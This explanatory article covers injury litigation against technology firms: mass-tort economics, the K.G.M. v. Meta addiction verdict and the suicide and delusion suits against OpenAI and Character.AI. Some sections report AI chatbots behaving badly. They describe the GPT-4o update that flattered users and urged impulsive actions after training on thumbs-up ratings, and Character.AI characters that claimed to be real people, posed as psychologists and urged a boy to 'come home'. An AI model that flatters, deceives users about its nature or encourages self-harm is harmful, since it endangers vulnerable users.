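# The lawyers who sue over chatbot harm: from social media addiction suits to "AI injury attorneys"

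## How injury suits against technology companies work

ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers messages in ordinary language, was released by the San Francisco company OpenAI in November 2022. Between August 2025 and February 2026, a small group of American law firms sued OpenAI on behalf of users and their families, alleging that conversations with ChatGPT had driven people to suicide, delusions or violence. Two organisations filed most of the early cases. The Social Media Victims Law Center (SMVLC) is a Seattle firm that Matthew Bergman founded in 2021 to sue social media companies over harm to young people, and the Tech Justice Law Project (TJLP) is a litigation and advocacy organisation led by Meetali Jain. Some lawyers in the field now advertise as "AI injury attorneys", a marketing label and not a recognised legal specialty. The claims about ChatGPT in the complaints are allegations until a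 court finds them proved.

Injury suits over new technology rest mostly on an old body of law, product liability, which makes manufacturers and sellers liable for injuries from defective products. The way lawyers finance these suits is also old, and it explains much about which cases they file.

### Who pays for a suit

People with injury claims seldom pay a lawyer by the hour. They sign a contingency fee agreement, which gives the lawyer a share of whatever the client recovers and no fee if the case fails. The New York City Bar Association's *Contingency Fees* puts the ordinary share at 33%, though some agreements use a sliding scale. The lawyer also advances expenses, such as expert witnesses and medical examinations. According to the Association, these come out of the recovery before the lawyer calculates the percentage, and the written agreement settles who bears them if the case fails.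 The lawyer usually does, and so has money at stake in every case. *Harnessing Common Benefit Fees to Promote MDL Integrity* (Engstrom and Venook, 2023) reports that most injury lawyers turn away the majority of people who ask for help.

Suing a technology company is expensive. Most of the expense comes from discovery, when each side must hand over documents and its witnesses must answer questions under oath in depositions. In February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) granted a petition to coordinate suits against OpenAI. In the November 2025 petition, the plaintiffs' lawyers estimated that preparing eight cases would require depositions of at least 20 company personnel, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses, along with terabytes of records. Much of this work is the same for every client, such as an engineer's testimony about how OpenAI tested a model.

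A hypothetical example shows why that matters. Suppose the company depositions, document review and general experts cost $3 million in total, however many clients there are. Each client adds $100,000 in costs such as medical records and family witnesses, and each wins $1 million. The lawyer takes a third of what remains after costs.

| (invented figures) | One client | Fifty clients |
|---|---|---|
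| Recovery | $1 million | $50 million |
| Shared costs | $3 million | $3 million |
| Costs particular to each client | $0.1 million | $5 million |
| Left after costs | a loss of $2.1 million | $42 million |
| Lawyer's third | nothing | $14 million |
| Clients' share | nothing | $28 million, or $560,000 each |

With one client, the firm loses $2.1 million even if it wins the case, and the client gets nothing. With fifty clients, the shared work costs $60,000 per client. The table covers only wins. If all fifty claims won or lost together, as they might if they share one legal theory, the firm would be risking $8 million to earn $14 million, and it would come out ahead on average only if its chance of winning were above about 36%. A firm could sensibly take a single case if the award were $10 million, which is conceivable for a death, and it put its chance of winning above about 57%.

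Plaintiffs' lawyers told the San Francisco judge in July 2026 that about two dozen chatbot harm suits could become 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*).

A defendant facing many similar suits can prepare one defence and use it against every plaintiff. Rosenberg (2000) argued in *Mass Tort Class Actions* that the system favours defendants because plaintiffs who sue separately cannot make the best investment in the questions they share. The usual remedy is the mass tort, in which courts jointly manage many separate injury suits over the same product or conduct, while each plaintiff keeps an individual claim and individual damages. Some law firms also borrow to compete. The Washington Legal Foundation (2024), a pro-business legal advocacy group, cites litigation funders who say that funding for a single mass-tort firm now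 regularly exceeds $50 million.

Lawyers have less reason to be choosy, however, once a large proceeding is running. A few lead firms carry most of the common costs, and the judge can order the other lawyers to pay those firms a "common benefit" fee for their work. For the other lawyers, an extra client costs little and may bring in a fee. Engstrom and Venook add that judges sometimes award the lucrative leadership posts partly on the size of a lawyer's client list. They cite the litigation over 3M's military earplugs, in which the judge dismissed about 20,000 of some 290,000 claims because they lacked basic proof of military service.

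Business groups often say that 30–40% of claims in mass torts are meritless. Rave (2023), in *Multidistrict Litigation and the Field of Dreams*, found almost no evidence for that figure, and points out that a valid claim can be too expensive to bring alone. In chatbot suits, the more likely problem is causation. A death is easy to verify and chat logs can show that somebody used the product, but whether the product caused the death is open to dispute. Engstrom and Venook expect contestable causation to attract weak claims, and think it probably also keeps some people with good claims from suing.

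### What a plaintiff can claim

When a person dies, the family can usually bring two kinds of claim. A wrongful death action compensates the relatives for their own loss. A survival action continues the claim the dead person could have brought for harm suffered before death. Many case captions therefore name a parent or spouse suing "individually and as successor-in-interest". Living users bring ordinary personal injury claims.

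Strict liability makes the maker of a defective product liable even if it took reasonable care. The defect may be in the design, which every copy of the product shares, or it may be a "failure to warn" adequately about a danger the maker knew or should have known of. Under California law, a plaintiff can prove a design defect by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that the design's risks outweighed its benefits, taking into account any feasible safer design.

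McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes how one family used these rules. The parents of Zane Shamblin, who died by suicide at 23, allege that ChatGPT failed both tests. They name safer alternatives, such as a version that actually ended conversations about self-harm or one that brought in human help during a crisis. They also say OpenAI should have warned users about psychological dependency.

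Negligence is the claim that a company failed to take reasonable care. It overlaps with much of strict liability but depends on the company's conduct, so what its staff knew, and when, becomes central. Negligence per se lets a plaintiff show carelessness by proving that the defendant broke a statute meant to prevent that kind of harm. In the chatbot suits, that statute is mainly section 401(a) of California's Penal Code, which makes it a crime to deliberately aid, advise or encourage a suicide. Four of the eight cases in the November 2025 petition relied on it. Plaintiffs could find it hard to prove that encouragement was deliberate when it came from software.

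The plaintiffs also sue under California's unfair competition law. According to McGuireWoods, the Shamblins allege under it that ChatGPT in effect practised psychotherapy without a licence.

### Why the suits attack the design and not the words

The obvious complaint about a chatbot is that it said something terrible, and that is the complaint most exposed to two defences.

Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law, shields online services from civil claims over content that others supplied. Social media companies have used it to defeat suits about their users' posts. Courts have not settled whether it covers chatbots, because the model itself generates the reply.

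The First Amendment limits the power of government, courts included, to penalise speech for its content. If a chatbot's replies count as protected speech, damages for their content could be unconstitutional. Companies also argue that users have a right to receive those replies. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* covers a plaintiff contesting the free speech defence in federal court in October 2026.

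A plaintiff therefore has good reason to sue over how the company designed its product. The petition lists a memory that stores intimate details, a human-like manner, flattery, prompts to keep talking and availability at all hours. Lawyers developed this approach in suits against social media platforms, where courts have split on it, and then applied it to chatbots. Design is harder to separate from content than the pleadings suggest. An endless feed is a design feature whatever it contains, but flattery consists of words, so a jury will have to read the conversations to judge it.

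OpenAI can also argue that strict product liability applies to products and that ChatGPT is a service. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) notes that the company's filings call ChatGPT a "software-based service". The article also raises the difficulty of identifying a design defect in a language model. No programmer writes the individual replies, and Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, has written that developers do not know precisely why a model chooses the words it does. That makes it harder to point to the faulty part and describe a safer alternative. But developers do choose how to train and test a model, and OpenAI has published an unusually frank account of a mistake it made in that work.

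### GPT-4o and "AI psychosis"

The mistake concerned GPT-4o, the model called defective in most of the suits. OpenAI announced it on 13 May 2024 in *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) and made it available to free users as well as subscribers. On 24 and 25 April 2025 the company released an update that made the model markedly more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with users and flatter them. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". The company began withdrawing it on 28 April.

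In the same post, OpenAI explains how this probably happened. It trains its models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. For this update it had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but the formal evaluations looked good and none of the pre-launch tests tracked sycophancy. OpenAI released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

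A plaintiff's lawyer would want that document because it identifies a training choice, a missing test and an internal doubt that the company overrode. But the update it covers was live for less than a week, while the petition concerns deaths and other harms "in or after April 2025". To win on most of those, the plaintiffs will have to show that GPT-4o's ordinary versions were dangerously sycophantic too.

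OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored the older model for paying subscribers after protests. Some users had grown attached to it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow, likely for good* (2026). OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. By then, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, according to OpenAI (2026). Software developers could still use it through OpenAI's API.

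Journalists covering the suits often use the phrase "AI psychosis", a popular name for delusions or mania that people say chatbot use caused or made worse. It is not a medical diagnosis, and applying it to someone does not establish that a chatbot made them ill or that they were well beforehand. It also doesn't describe every plaintiff, since some of the suits are chiefly about suicide. In the petition, the lawyers use a more clinical-sounding phrase, "AI-related delusional disorder", for all eight cases, but this is their wording, and they will need medical experts to prove the condition and its link to chatbots.

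### From filing to settlement

A mass tort begins with separate complaints, often in several courts. In California the lawyers can then ask for a Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP), which puts related suits from different counties before one judge. The cases must share important questions of fact or law, and using a single judge must serve justice better, given factors such as convenience, how far each case has got and the risk of contradictory rulings. The cases need not be identical. The petition relied on a 1992 appeal decision in favour of coordinating some 600 breast implant suits, even though the implants, makers and injuries differed.

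The federal counterpart is multidistrict litigation (MDL). According to the Federal Judicial Center, an MDL judge has all the powers of the original court but normally cannot hold the trial, so cases that do not end before trial return to their original courts. A JCCP judge can hear the cases for all purposes, including trial.

In California, the first major dispute is usually over a demurrer, in which the defendant argues that the complaint fails in law even if every fact alleged in it is true. The lawyers behind the petition expected OpenAI to raise the First Amendment at this stage. If the defendant wins, it avoids discovery altogether, and the plaintiffs' firms lose relatively little because they have not yet paid for depositions. If the claims survive, discovery begins in earnest and costs rise.

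The next stage is challenges to experts. Under *Sargon*, a 2012 state supreme court decision, California judges exclude expert opinion that is speculative or lacks a sound basis. In these cases the plaintiffs need experts to testify that a chatbot can cause or worsen delusions or suicidal thinking, and that it did so in this particular person. If the judge excludes that testimony, the defendant can ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial, and may well get it.

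Courts hold bellwether trials instead of trying dozens of cases one after another. These early trials of a few cases test the evidence and give both sides an idea of what the rest are worth. The name comes from the belled male sheep, or wether, that led a flock, according to JD Supra's *MDLs and Bellwether Trials*. How much the results should influence the remaining cases is debatable. The Rhode Center's *Bellwether Trials*, from a Stanford guide for judges, warns that drawing conclusions about other people's cases raises due process concerns, because nobody has considered those cases individually. The sample can also be skewed. Rave describes defendants overpaying to settle strong bellwethers and plaintiffs' lawyers dropping cases they could in good faith have tried.

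Most mass torts that get this far end in a settlement covering many claims, and claimants often must meet set criteria to receive money. The chatbot suits are at an earlier stage. In November 2025 the petitioners wrote that no product liability case over chatbot harm had gone to trial, and on 1 December 2026 KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families in San Francisco as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

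## K.G.M. v. Meta and the social media addiction cases

Several of the lawyers now suing OpenAI had spent years suing the owners of Instagram, YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok. They alleged that the companies had designed these apps to be addictive and that this had harmed children's mental health. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury accepted the argument for the first time, in K.G.M. v. Meta.

### From asbestos to Instagram

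Matthew Bergman was an asbestos lawyer in Seattle for more than two decades before he turned to technology companies. His clients had mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, or had lost a relative to it. Mesothelioma patients have often breathed dust from several manufacturers' products over their working lives, so their lawyers can seldom prove that one product alone caused the disease. Instead, they try to show that each product contributed substantially. Company records are also important because they can show that executives knew of the danger and kept selling.

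Much of this also applies to social media. A depressed teenager has usually used several apps, and the best evidence of what the companies knew is in their own files. But the medical evidence helps these plaintiffs less, because mesothelioma has few causes other than asbestos, while adolescent depression has many causes. Social media addiction is also not a diagnosis in the manual that American psychiatrists use.

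The Social Media Victims Law Center (2025), which Bergman founded in 2021, says it aims to use product liability to make technology companies put consumer safety at the forefront of their economic analysis. The idea is that a company will remove a danger from its product once the injuries cost it enough money.

In May 2021, in Lemmon v. Snap, a federal appeals court let parents whose sons had died in a high-speed car crash sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. The court held that Section 230 did not protect Snap, because the parents were suing over the company's own design and not over anything another user had posted. Later that year, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, knew Instagram could harm teenagers, especially girls. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) traces a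 later investigation by state attorneys general to that reporting. So by the end of 2021, plaintiffs' lawyers had a precedent for getting round Section 230 and good reason to want Meta's internal documents.

### Suing over the features

The suits were gathered into two large California proceedings. Judge Carolyn Kuhl runs the state one, JCCP 5255, in Los Angeles, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers has run the federal multidistrict litigation (MDL) in Oakland since 2022. The four main defendants are Meta, Snap, YouTube's owner Google, and TikTok's owner ByteDance (Atkins, 2026, *California Cases To Watch In 2026*). The federal proceeding also includes claims by school districts, attorneys general and Native American tribes. The Los Angeles proceeding had grown to nearly 3,000 cases as its second trial approached, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge sets two new social media addiction trials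 for 2027*.

The plaintiffs argue that an app is a product, like a car, rather than a place where people publish things, so the company that makes it must take care over its design. The design features that K.G.M.'s lawyers considered dangerous included endless feeds, autoplaying videos, constant notifications and beauty filters. Other complaints also include poor parental controls and weak age checks, which let in children below the official minimum age.

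Next the lawyers have to connect the injury to those features. They argue that an endless feed keeps a child on the app whatever it shows, so no particular post is to blame. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) quotes their comparison of the apps to a "digital casino". Finally, they have to show what the company knew. If its own research showed that children were using the app compulsively, they argue, it should have changed the design or at least warned parents.

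A plaintiff who argues this way gives up relying on the posts in a teenager's history, which may be some of the most upsetting evidence, because using them invites the Section 230 defence.

The companies have argued throughout that the distinction is false. In October 2025 they asked Kuhl to end the first three bellwether cases before trial. According to Bloomberg Government's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial*, they argued that the alleged harm came from content posted to the apps, and that the plaintiffs could not show the design directly caused their problems.

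Some commentators with no stake in the cases agree. Mike Masnick, editor of the technology site Techdirt, doubted that anyone would become addicted to an Instagram that kept its endless scroll and notifications but showed only videos of paint drying. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, objects that what the plaintiffs call design consists of editorial decisions about how to present other people's posts, which is a publisher's work.

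Masnick's example shows that people need something worth watching before they get hooked, but it doesn't rule out that the features make a difference. A casino also needs games that people want to play, and the absence of clocks may still keep them at the tables longer. The objection is stronger as a point about proof. Children always encounter an endless feed together with its content, so a jury can't easily tell how much of the harm would have happened without the endless scrolling.

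### How the judges ruled

Kuhl and Gonzalez Rogers first ruled on the theory within about a month of each other, but they let different parts of it proceed. On 13 October 2023, Kuhl dismissed the strict product liability claims because she thought that law built around tangible goods did not fit social media platforms. She let the plaintiffs sue for negligence and pursue a claim that Meta had fraudulently concealed the risks. She also held that Section 230 did not bar a claim that the features themselves had caused harm.

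Gonzalez Rogers assessed each alleged defect separately in her ruling of 14 November 2023. She let product liability claims proceed over weak age checks, missing parental controls, appearance-altering filters and obstacles to deleting an account. But she held that Section 230 blocked claims over endless feeds, recommendation algorithms and the lack of default time limits, because these concerned how a company publishes what its users post.

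The plaintiffs could sue over endless feeds in the Los Angeles state court, but only for negligence. In Oakland, they could claim that parts of an app other than the feed were defective products. The state court was therefore a better venue for a client whose main complaint was compulsive scrolling.

Kuhl made her next important ruling on 5 November 2025, after the two sides had exchanged evidence. She removed one negligence allegation from one bellwether case and sent the other claims to trial, as Bloomberg Law's *Social Media Giants Must Stand Trial on Addiction Claims* (2025) reported. The next day, SMVLC and TJLP announced seven suits against OpenAI.

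### The trial of K.G.M.'s claims

K.G.M., whom her lawyers called Kaley, is from Chico, California. She sued in 2023, at 17, and was 20 when the jury reached its verdict. She started using YouTube at six. Accounts of her testimony differ on whether she joined Instagram at nine (Newsday, 2026) or 11 (Michigan Public), but both ages are below the minimum of 13. She told the jury that she developed depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance, as she compared herself with other people and edited her face with filters. At school she would slip off to the bathroom to check how many likes she had received.

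Her suit named four companies, but only two went to trial. Snap settled on 20 January 2026. TikTok agreed to settle on 27 January, hours before jury selection began, according to Bloomberg Government's *TikTok Joins Snap Settling Youth Addiction Suit Before Trial* (2026). Neither company disclosed the terms.

SMVLC brought the case, as Daily Journal reported, but Mark Lanier, who founded The Lanier Law Firm in Texas in 1990, led the trial. Joseph VanZandt of Beasley Allen had argued for Kaley at the pretrial stage. Firms often divide mass tort cases this way, since the firm that finds the clients may not have the most courtroom experience or the most money to spend on a trial. The Lanier firm had a background in asbestos litigation, as Bergman did, and had also worked on the litigation over opioids and Johnson & Johnson's talc. Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in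 California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation* says that the firm has won more than $20 billion for clients, and credits Rachel Lanier, its managing attorney, with co-leading the trial team. She has since become co-lead counsel in the California ChatGPT cases.

Over about five weeks, the plaintiff's lawyers built much of their case from Meta's internal documents. One included the advice that to "win big with teens" the company had to attract them as tweens, before their teenage years. Another showed that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, even though Instagram officially barred them. The documents suggested that Meta knew it had users below the minimum age and considered them valuable.

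Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, testified that the company had always made young users' safety a priority, and asked why people would keep using a product if they were having a bad experience. That is a weak answer to a claim of addiction, since addicted people keep using things that make them unhappy. Lanier ended his questioning by having colleagues hold up a 35-foot collage of selfies that Kaley had posted, many of them filtered. One juror told reporters afterwards that Zuckerberg's shifting testimony had not sat well with the jury. In Law360's *How A Texas Pastor Beat Mark Zuckerberg In Landmark Trial*, Lanier attributed this to having caught a well-prepared witness off guard.

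The main dispute was over what had made Kaley ill. Meta pointed to a turbulent home life, and her medical records described emotional and physical abuse. The company also said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube's lawyers compared the platform to television and produced usage data showing that Kaley had watched YouTube Shorts, its endless feed of short videos launched in 2020, for about one minute a day on average. Both companies said that no scientific proof links social media to mental illness and pointed to safety tools they already offered.

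These were serious points. YouTube's figure was probably the most awkward for the plaintiff, because it concerned the feature her lawyers most wanted to blame, but it left out her other viewing on YouTube, where videos also play automatically. The law required her to show that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm, not that the apps were the only cause of her problems or even the main one. A jury could therefore believe everything Meta said about her family and still find against the company.

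Because of Section 230, the court also told jurors to disregard the content of the posts and videos Kaley had seen. It is hard to know how well anyone can judge an app's effect on a child without considering what the child saw on it.

### The verdict and the appeals

After more than 40 hours of deliberation, the jury found for Kaley on 25 March 2026. It decided that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing or operating their platforms, knew the platforms could be dangerous for minors, and failed to give adequate warning. In a California civil trial, at least nine of the 12 jurors must agree on each question, and here the same ten agreed on all of them.

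The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and held Meta 70% responsible and YouTube 30%. It then found that the companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud, which allowed it to add $3 million in punitive damages. The total came to $4.2 million for Meta and $1.8 million for YouTube. Lanier had shown the jurors a jar of M&Ms, each representing a billion dollars of the companies' value, and admitted afterwards that he had expected a larger award. One juror told reporters that some jurors had wanted a higher figure but worried about giving one young woman so much money at once.

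The jury was deciding whether the companies had been negligent, because Kuhl had dismissed the strict liability claims in 2023. Michigan Public therefore overstated the legal finding when it described the verdict as the first time a jury had found that social media apps should be treated as defective products, though the plaintiff's lawyers did present the case that way. The suits against OpenAI plead both negligence and strict liability. K.G.M. v. Meta is a useful precedent for their negligence claims but gives a judge much less guidance on whether software counts as a product.

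The award is small for a case of this size. An ordinary one-third fee would bring the lawyers $2 million, less than some firms spend preparing a single complicated trial. But at $6 million each, the nearly 3,000 Los Angeles cases would total about $18 billion. The actual total will be lower because many cases will be weaker and some plaintiffs will lose, but even a fraction of that sum would change what the companies are willing to pay to settle.

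Meta and Google both asked Kuhl for a new trial or for judgment notwithstanding the verdict, a ruling that the evidence or the law could not support the jury's decision. She refused in June 2026. Daily Journal's *Judge upholds $6M social media addiction verdict against Meta, YouTube* (2026) reports her conclusion that neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment barred claims centred on addictive design. Meta filed its notice of appeal on 7 July, according to *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict* (So, 2026), and YouTube followed within days. Huamani (2026) reported in *YouTube appeals verdict, argues it isn’t a social media platform* that YouTube still argues it is not a social media platform.

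The appeals threaten the verdict. If a higher court takes the same view of endless feeds that Gonzalez Rogers took in 2023, much of the evidence in Kaley's trial will have concerned something she could not sue over. Peter Ormerod, a law professor at Villanova University, told Newsday that the companies would probably have to lose on appeal and in more bellwether trials before national settlements like those over tobacco or opioids became likely.

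### Meta settles with the states

Meta did agree to a very large settlement five months later, but with the 29 states that had sued it in the federal proceeding in 2023. The states sued under their own consumer protection laws and a federal law on children's online privacy. They accused Meta of designing features that drove compulsive use, misleading the public about the risks, and collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. A state bringing such a case generally doesn't have to prove that the product made any particular child ill, so it avoids the argument over family history that took up so much of Kaley's trial.

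The day before Kaley's verdict, a New Mexico jury in a similar case ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms. A judge there later ordered it to pay another $567 million, as Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids* reported.

In the federal case, Gonzalez Rogers mostly refused both sides' requests to decide it without a trial. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went to trial first, in Oakland, on 18 August 2026. *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California* (Bansal, 2026) explains that the eight jurors had only an advisory role and that the judge would make the final decision. Meta had said in a court filing that the penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, but legal experts considered that unlikely, if not impossible. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, testified that the company consistently put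 profit ahead of safety. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had just begun to defend its record when the two sides settled on 26 August.

The deal covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, according to MLex (2026), and about $5 billion more on certain conditions. Around $600 million of the total concerns the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal, not addiction. The guaranteed sum averages about $1.2 billion a year, or about 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

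The changes to the apps may well cost Meta more than the payments. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18 and a block between midnight and 6am, both of which only a parent can lift. Meta must also silence notifications at night and during school hours, hide the number of likes from minors, ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, offer a non-personalised feed, check users' ages more reliably and admit an independent auditor. The states obtained the default time limits by agreement, although Gonzalez Rogers had ruled in 2023 that plaintiffs could not sue over their absence.

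Lawyers wrote the time limit, the overnight block and the rule about likes on this list without referring to any post, which suggests that remedies can separate design from content. This doesn't settle Masnick's objection, which is about what caused the harm.

Ortutay and Chan report that the states will receive the extra $5 billion only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar protections, including a one-hour daily limit, and together pay the same amount. Meta says that the whole industry needs the same rules because teenagers move freely between apps. That is plausible, but shared rules would also benefit Meta, which would otherwise be sending its young users to rivals after two hours. The condition gives almost every state a financial reason to press those rivals to agree.

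William Tong, Connecticut's attorney general, said that Meta had "essentially surrendered at trial". Meta presented the agreement as an extension of its existing work for parents and teenagers. Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal the day it was announced, after questioning the lawyers about its details, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. The money goes to the states, and individual plaintiffs must still pursue their own claims.

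### Later bellwethers

No other bellwether plaintiff in the Los Angeles or federal injury cases had reached a verdict by early November 2026. R.K.C., a boy from Florida, was due to have the second Los Angeles trial in the summer. He reached confidential settlements with Google, TikTok and Snap, then dropped his claim against Meta days before jury selection. Meta said it had paid him nothing, Daily Journal reported.

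The next plaintiffs were K.D.B., an 18-year-old woman from Mississippi, and S.J., a 16-year-old girl. K.D.B. settled with Meta on 30 October, during jury selection, which left both plaintiffs facing Snap, according to *Woman Settles With Meta; She, Second Plaintiff Proceed to Trial vs. Snap* (2026). Snap settled with both on 2 November, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*. In the federal proceeding, the first bellwether trial was due to begin in June with the Breathitt County schools in Kentucky as plaintiff, but all four companies settled beforehand, according to Daily Journal.

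| Plaintiff | Meta | YouTube | Snap | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K.G.M. | lost at trial, $4.2 million | lost at trial, $1.8 million | settled | settled |
| Breathitt County schools | settled | settled | settled | settled |
| R.K.C. | plaintiff dropped the claim | settled | settled | settled |
| K.D.B. | settled | not in the trial | settled | not in the trial |
| S.J. | not in the trial | not in the trial | settled | not in the trial |

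The plaintiffs' lawyers can point out that defendants keep settling to avoid juries, and Meta can reply that R.K.C. dropped his claim when it refused to pay him. Neither side knows much about what an average case is worth, because the settlement amounts are confidential and the only publicly known amount is under appeal. The settlements and the dropped claim may have left the kind of skewed sample that Rave describes.

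More trials are due in 2027. The first in federal court, in January, is to be the case of the Tucson school district in Arizona. In Los Angeles, Kuhl has set the next round for 16 March and wants three cases ready, though she may not try all of them on that date. The argument over causation is likely to resemble the one in Kaley's trial. Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* reported that in September 2026 the two sides were disputing whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes.

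## Garcia v. Character Technologies and the move to chatbots

In October 2024, more than a year before K.G.M.'s trial, SMVLC and TJLP extended the argument about harmful design to chatbots. They sued Character Technologies, which makes the chatbot app Character.AI, on behalf of Megan Garcia, a Florida lawyer. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February after months of conversations on the app. In the petition that the San Francisco Superior Court later granted, the two organisations describe this as the country's first wrongful death suit against an AI company. The defendants settled before trial, but by then a federal judge had ruled on whether a chatbot's words are speech and whether a chatbot is a product, two questions that also matter to OpenAI.

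### The Tech Justice Law Project

Before working on technology, Bergman handled asbestos cases and Meetali Jain worked in human rights law. According to Tech Justice Law's *Meet Our Team*, Jain began her career representing detainees accused of terrorism after the attacks of September 2001, including at Guantánamo Bay. In 2017 she began working on online disinformation at the campaign group Avaaz.

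In the podcast interview *EVAP Ep 50 Meetali Jain* (Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, 2026), Jain recalls warning Facebook about hate speech against Muslims in the Indian state of Assam. Facebook offered to make her small team a "trusted partner" in moderating content, which she thought ridiculous coming from such a rich company. In investigations like this one, her colleagues sent Facebook spreadsheets of harmful posts, and it would remove perhaps a third of them. Jain concluded that campaigners should concentrate on how companies design their products, because chasing individual posts would never end. Bergman had reached the same conclusion, but because design claims could get past Section 230.

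Jain founded TJLP in 2023, after watching the industry's lobbyists defeat bill after bill and companies go to court to challenge the few that passed. TJLP planned to help private lawyers and state attorneys general by finding them experts and writing amicus briefs, which are arguments from people outside a case. Jain didn't expect it to bring its own suits so soon. Then in May 2024 Garcia called, looking for a lawyer. Jain remembers having to look up what an AI chatbot was after she hung up.

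Tech Justice Law Project's *Donate Now* asks the public for donations and describes the project as a legal initiative of Campaign for Accountability, a non-profit watchdog. The organisation is now called Tech Justice Law and has its own board. Its team page lists several plaintiffs' lawyers as advisers, including a partner at Motley Rice, but does not name its funders.

A firm that relies on contingency fees has to consider whether a case will cover its costs. Donations allow TJLP to take cases mainly because they might change the law, and to do unpaid work. In August 2026, for example, one of its lawyers testified about digital platforms before the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, according to Tech Justice Law.

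The difference is smaller in practice. TJLP brings most of its chatbot suits with SMVLC or other firms that need fees, and non-profit status alone doesn't stop an organisation from receiving them. TJLP also has to be selective. About 250 people had contacted it about chatbot harm by July 2026, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘Social media on steroids’* (2026), far more than it has represented in court.

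### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities or roles such as a teacher. The *Order* (2025) of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarises Garcia's account, which the judge had to assume was true at that stage. Sewell downloaded the app in April 2023. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, and wrote in a journal that he had fallen in love with one, Daenerys Targaryen. Some of his conversations with the characters were sexual. He became withdrawn, left his school basketball team and began paying $9.99 a month for the premium version.

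His parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder. The therapist didn't know about Character.AI and blamed social media. At trial, the defendants could have used this to suggest another cause.

In his last messages, Sewell told the Daenerys character that he would come home to her, and it urged him to. Garcia's lawyers treat this as encouragement to die, but the messages do not mention death, so a suit based on this exchange alone would have been weak.

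The lawyers also blamed the design of the app. Some of the alleged defects resembled those in the social media suits, such as the failure to confirm users' ages and the lack of a way to report problems. Users also couldn't exclude indecent content. Until August 2024, the app was rated suitable for children 12 and over.

Other defects were specific to chatbots. The characters stuttered, said "uhm" and showed moving dots as if typing. Many insisted they were real people when users asked, and some had labels such as "Psychologist". In Marketplace's *Can close connections with AI chatbots harm kids* (2025), Jain describes a move from social media's attention economy to an "intimacy economy", in which companies offer chatbots as a cure for loneliness. A child can become emotionally attached to a companion chatbot, rather than just hooked on watching an endless feed.

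Garcia also sued Google and the founders of Character Technologies, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. The two men had developed LaMDA, a conversational model, as engineers at Google. In 2021 Google refused to let them release it, citing its safety and fairness policies, and they left that November to start their own company. Google began supplying the company with cloud computing in 2023, and in August 2024 Character Technologies announced that Google would license its model in a $2.7 billion deal. Google also rehired both founders.

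Garcia's lawyers alleged that the founders of Character Technologies had set up the company to get around Google's safety rules. Google denies any role in designing or managing the start-up's technology. The allegation gave Garcia a defendant, Google, that could afford to pay damages.

### When the company's own model writes the words

In Kaley's trial, the jurors had to disregard the posts she had seen, because other people had made them. Garcia's lawyers could put Sewell's conversations at the centre of their case, because Character Technologies' own model had generated the replies. ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* reports that they argued Section 230 did not apply. The defendants relied mainly on other arguments, and the judge did not discuss Section 230 in her ruling, so the case did not resolve whether it applies.

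Section 230 could still cause more trouble for plaintiffs suing over Character.AI than for those suing over ChatGPT. Character.AI users can create characters for others to use by writing a name, a description and a definition. After Sewell's death, Jain found characters on the app that imitated him, presumably made by other users. The company could argue that whoever wrote a character's instructions supplied part of what it later said, while an ordinary ChatGPT conversation usually involves no third person to blame. Garcia argued that even custom characters depend mainly on the company's programming and training data.

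But a plaintiff who sues over a chatbot's words still has to address the First Amendment, and courts have generally refused to apply strict product liability to words and ideas.

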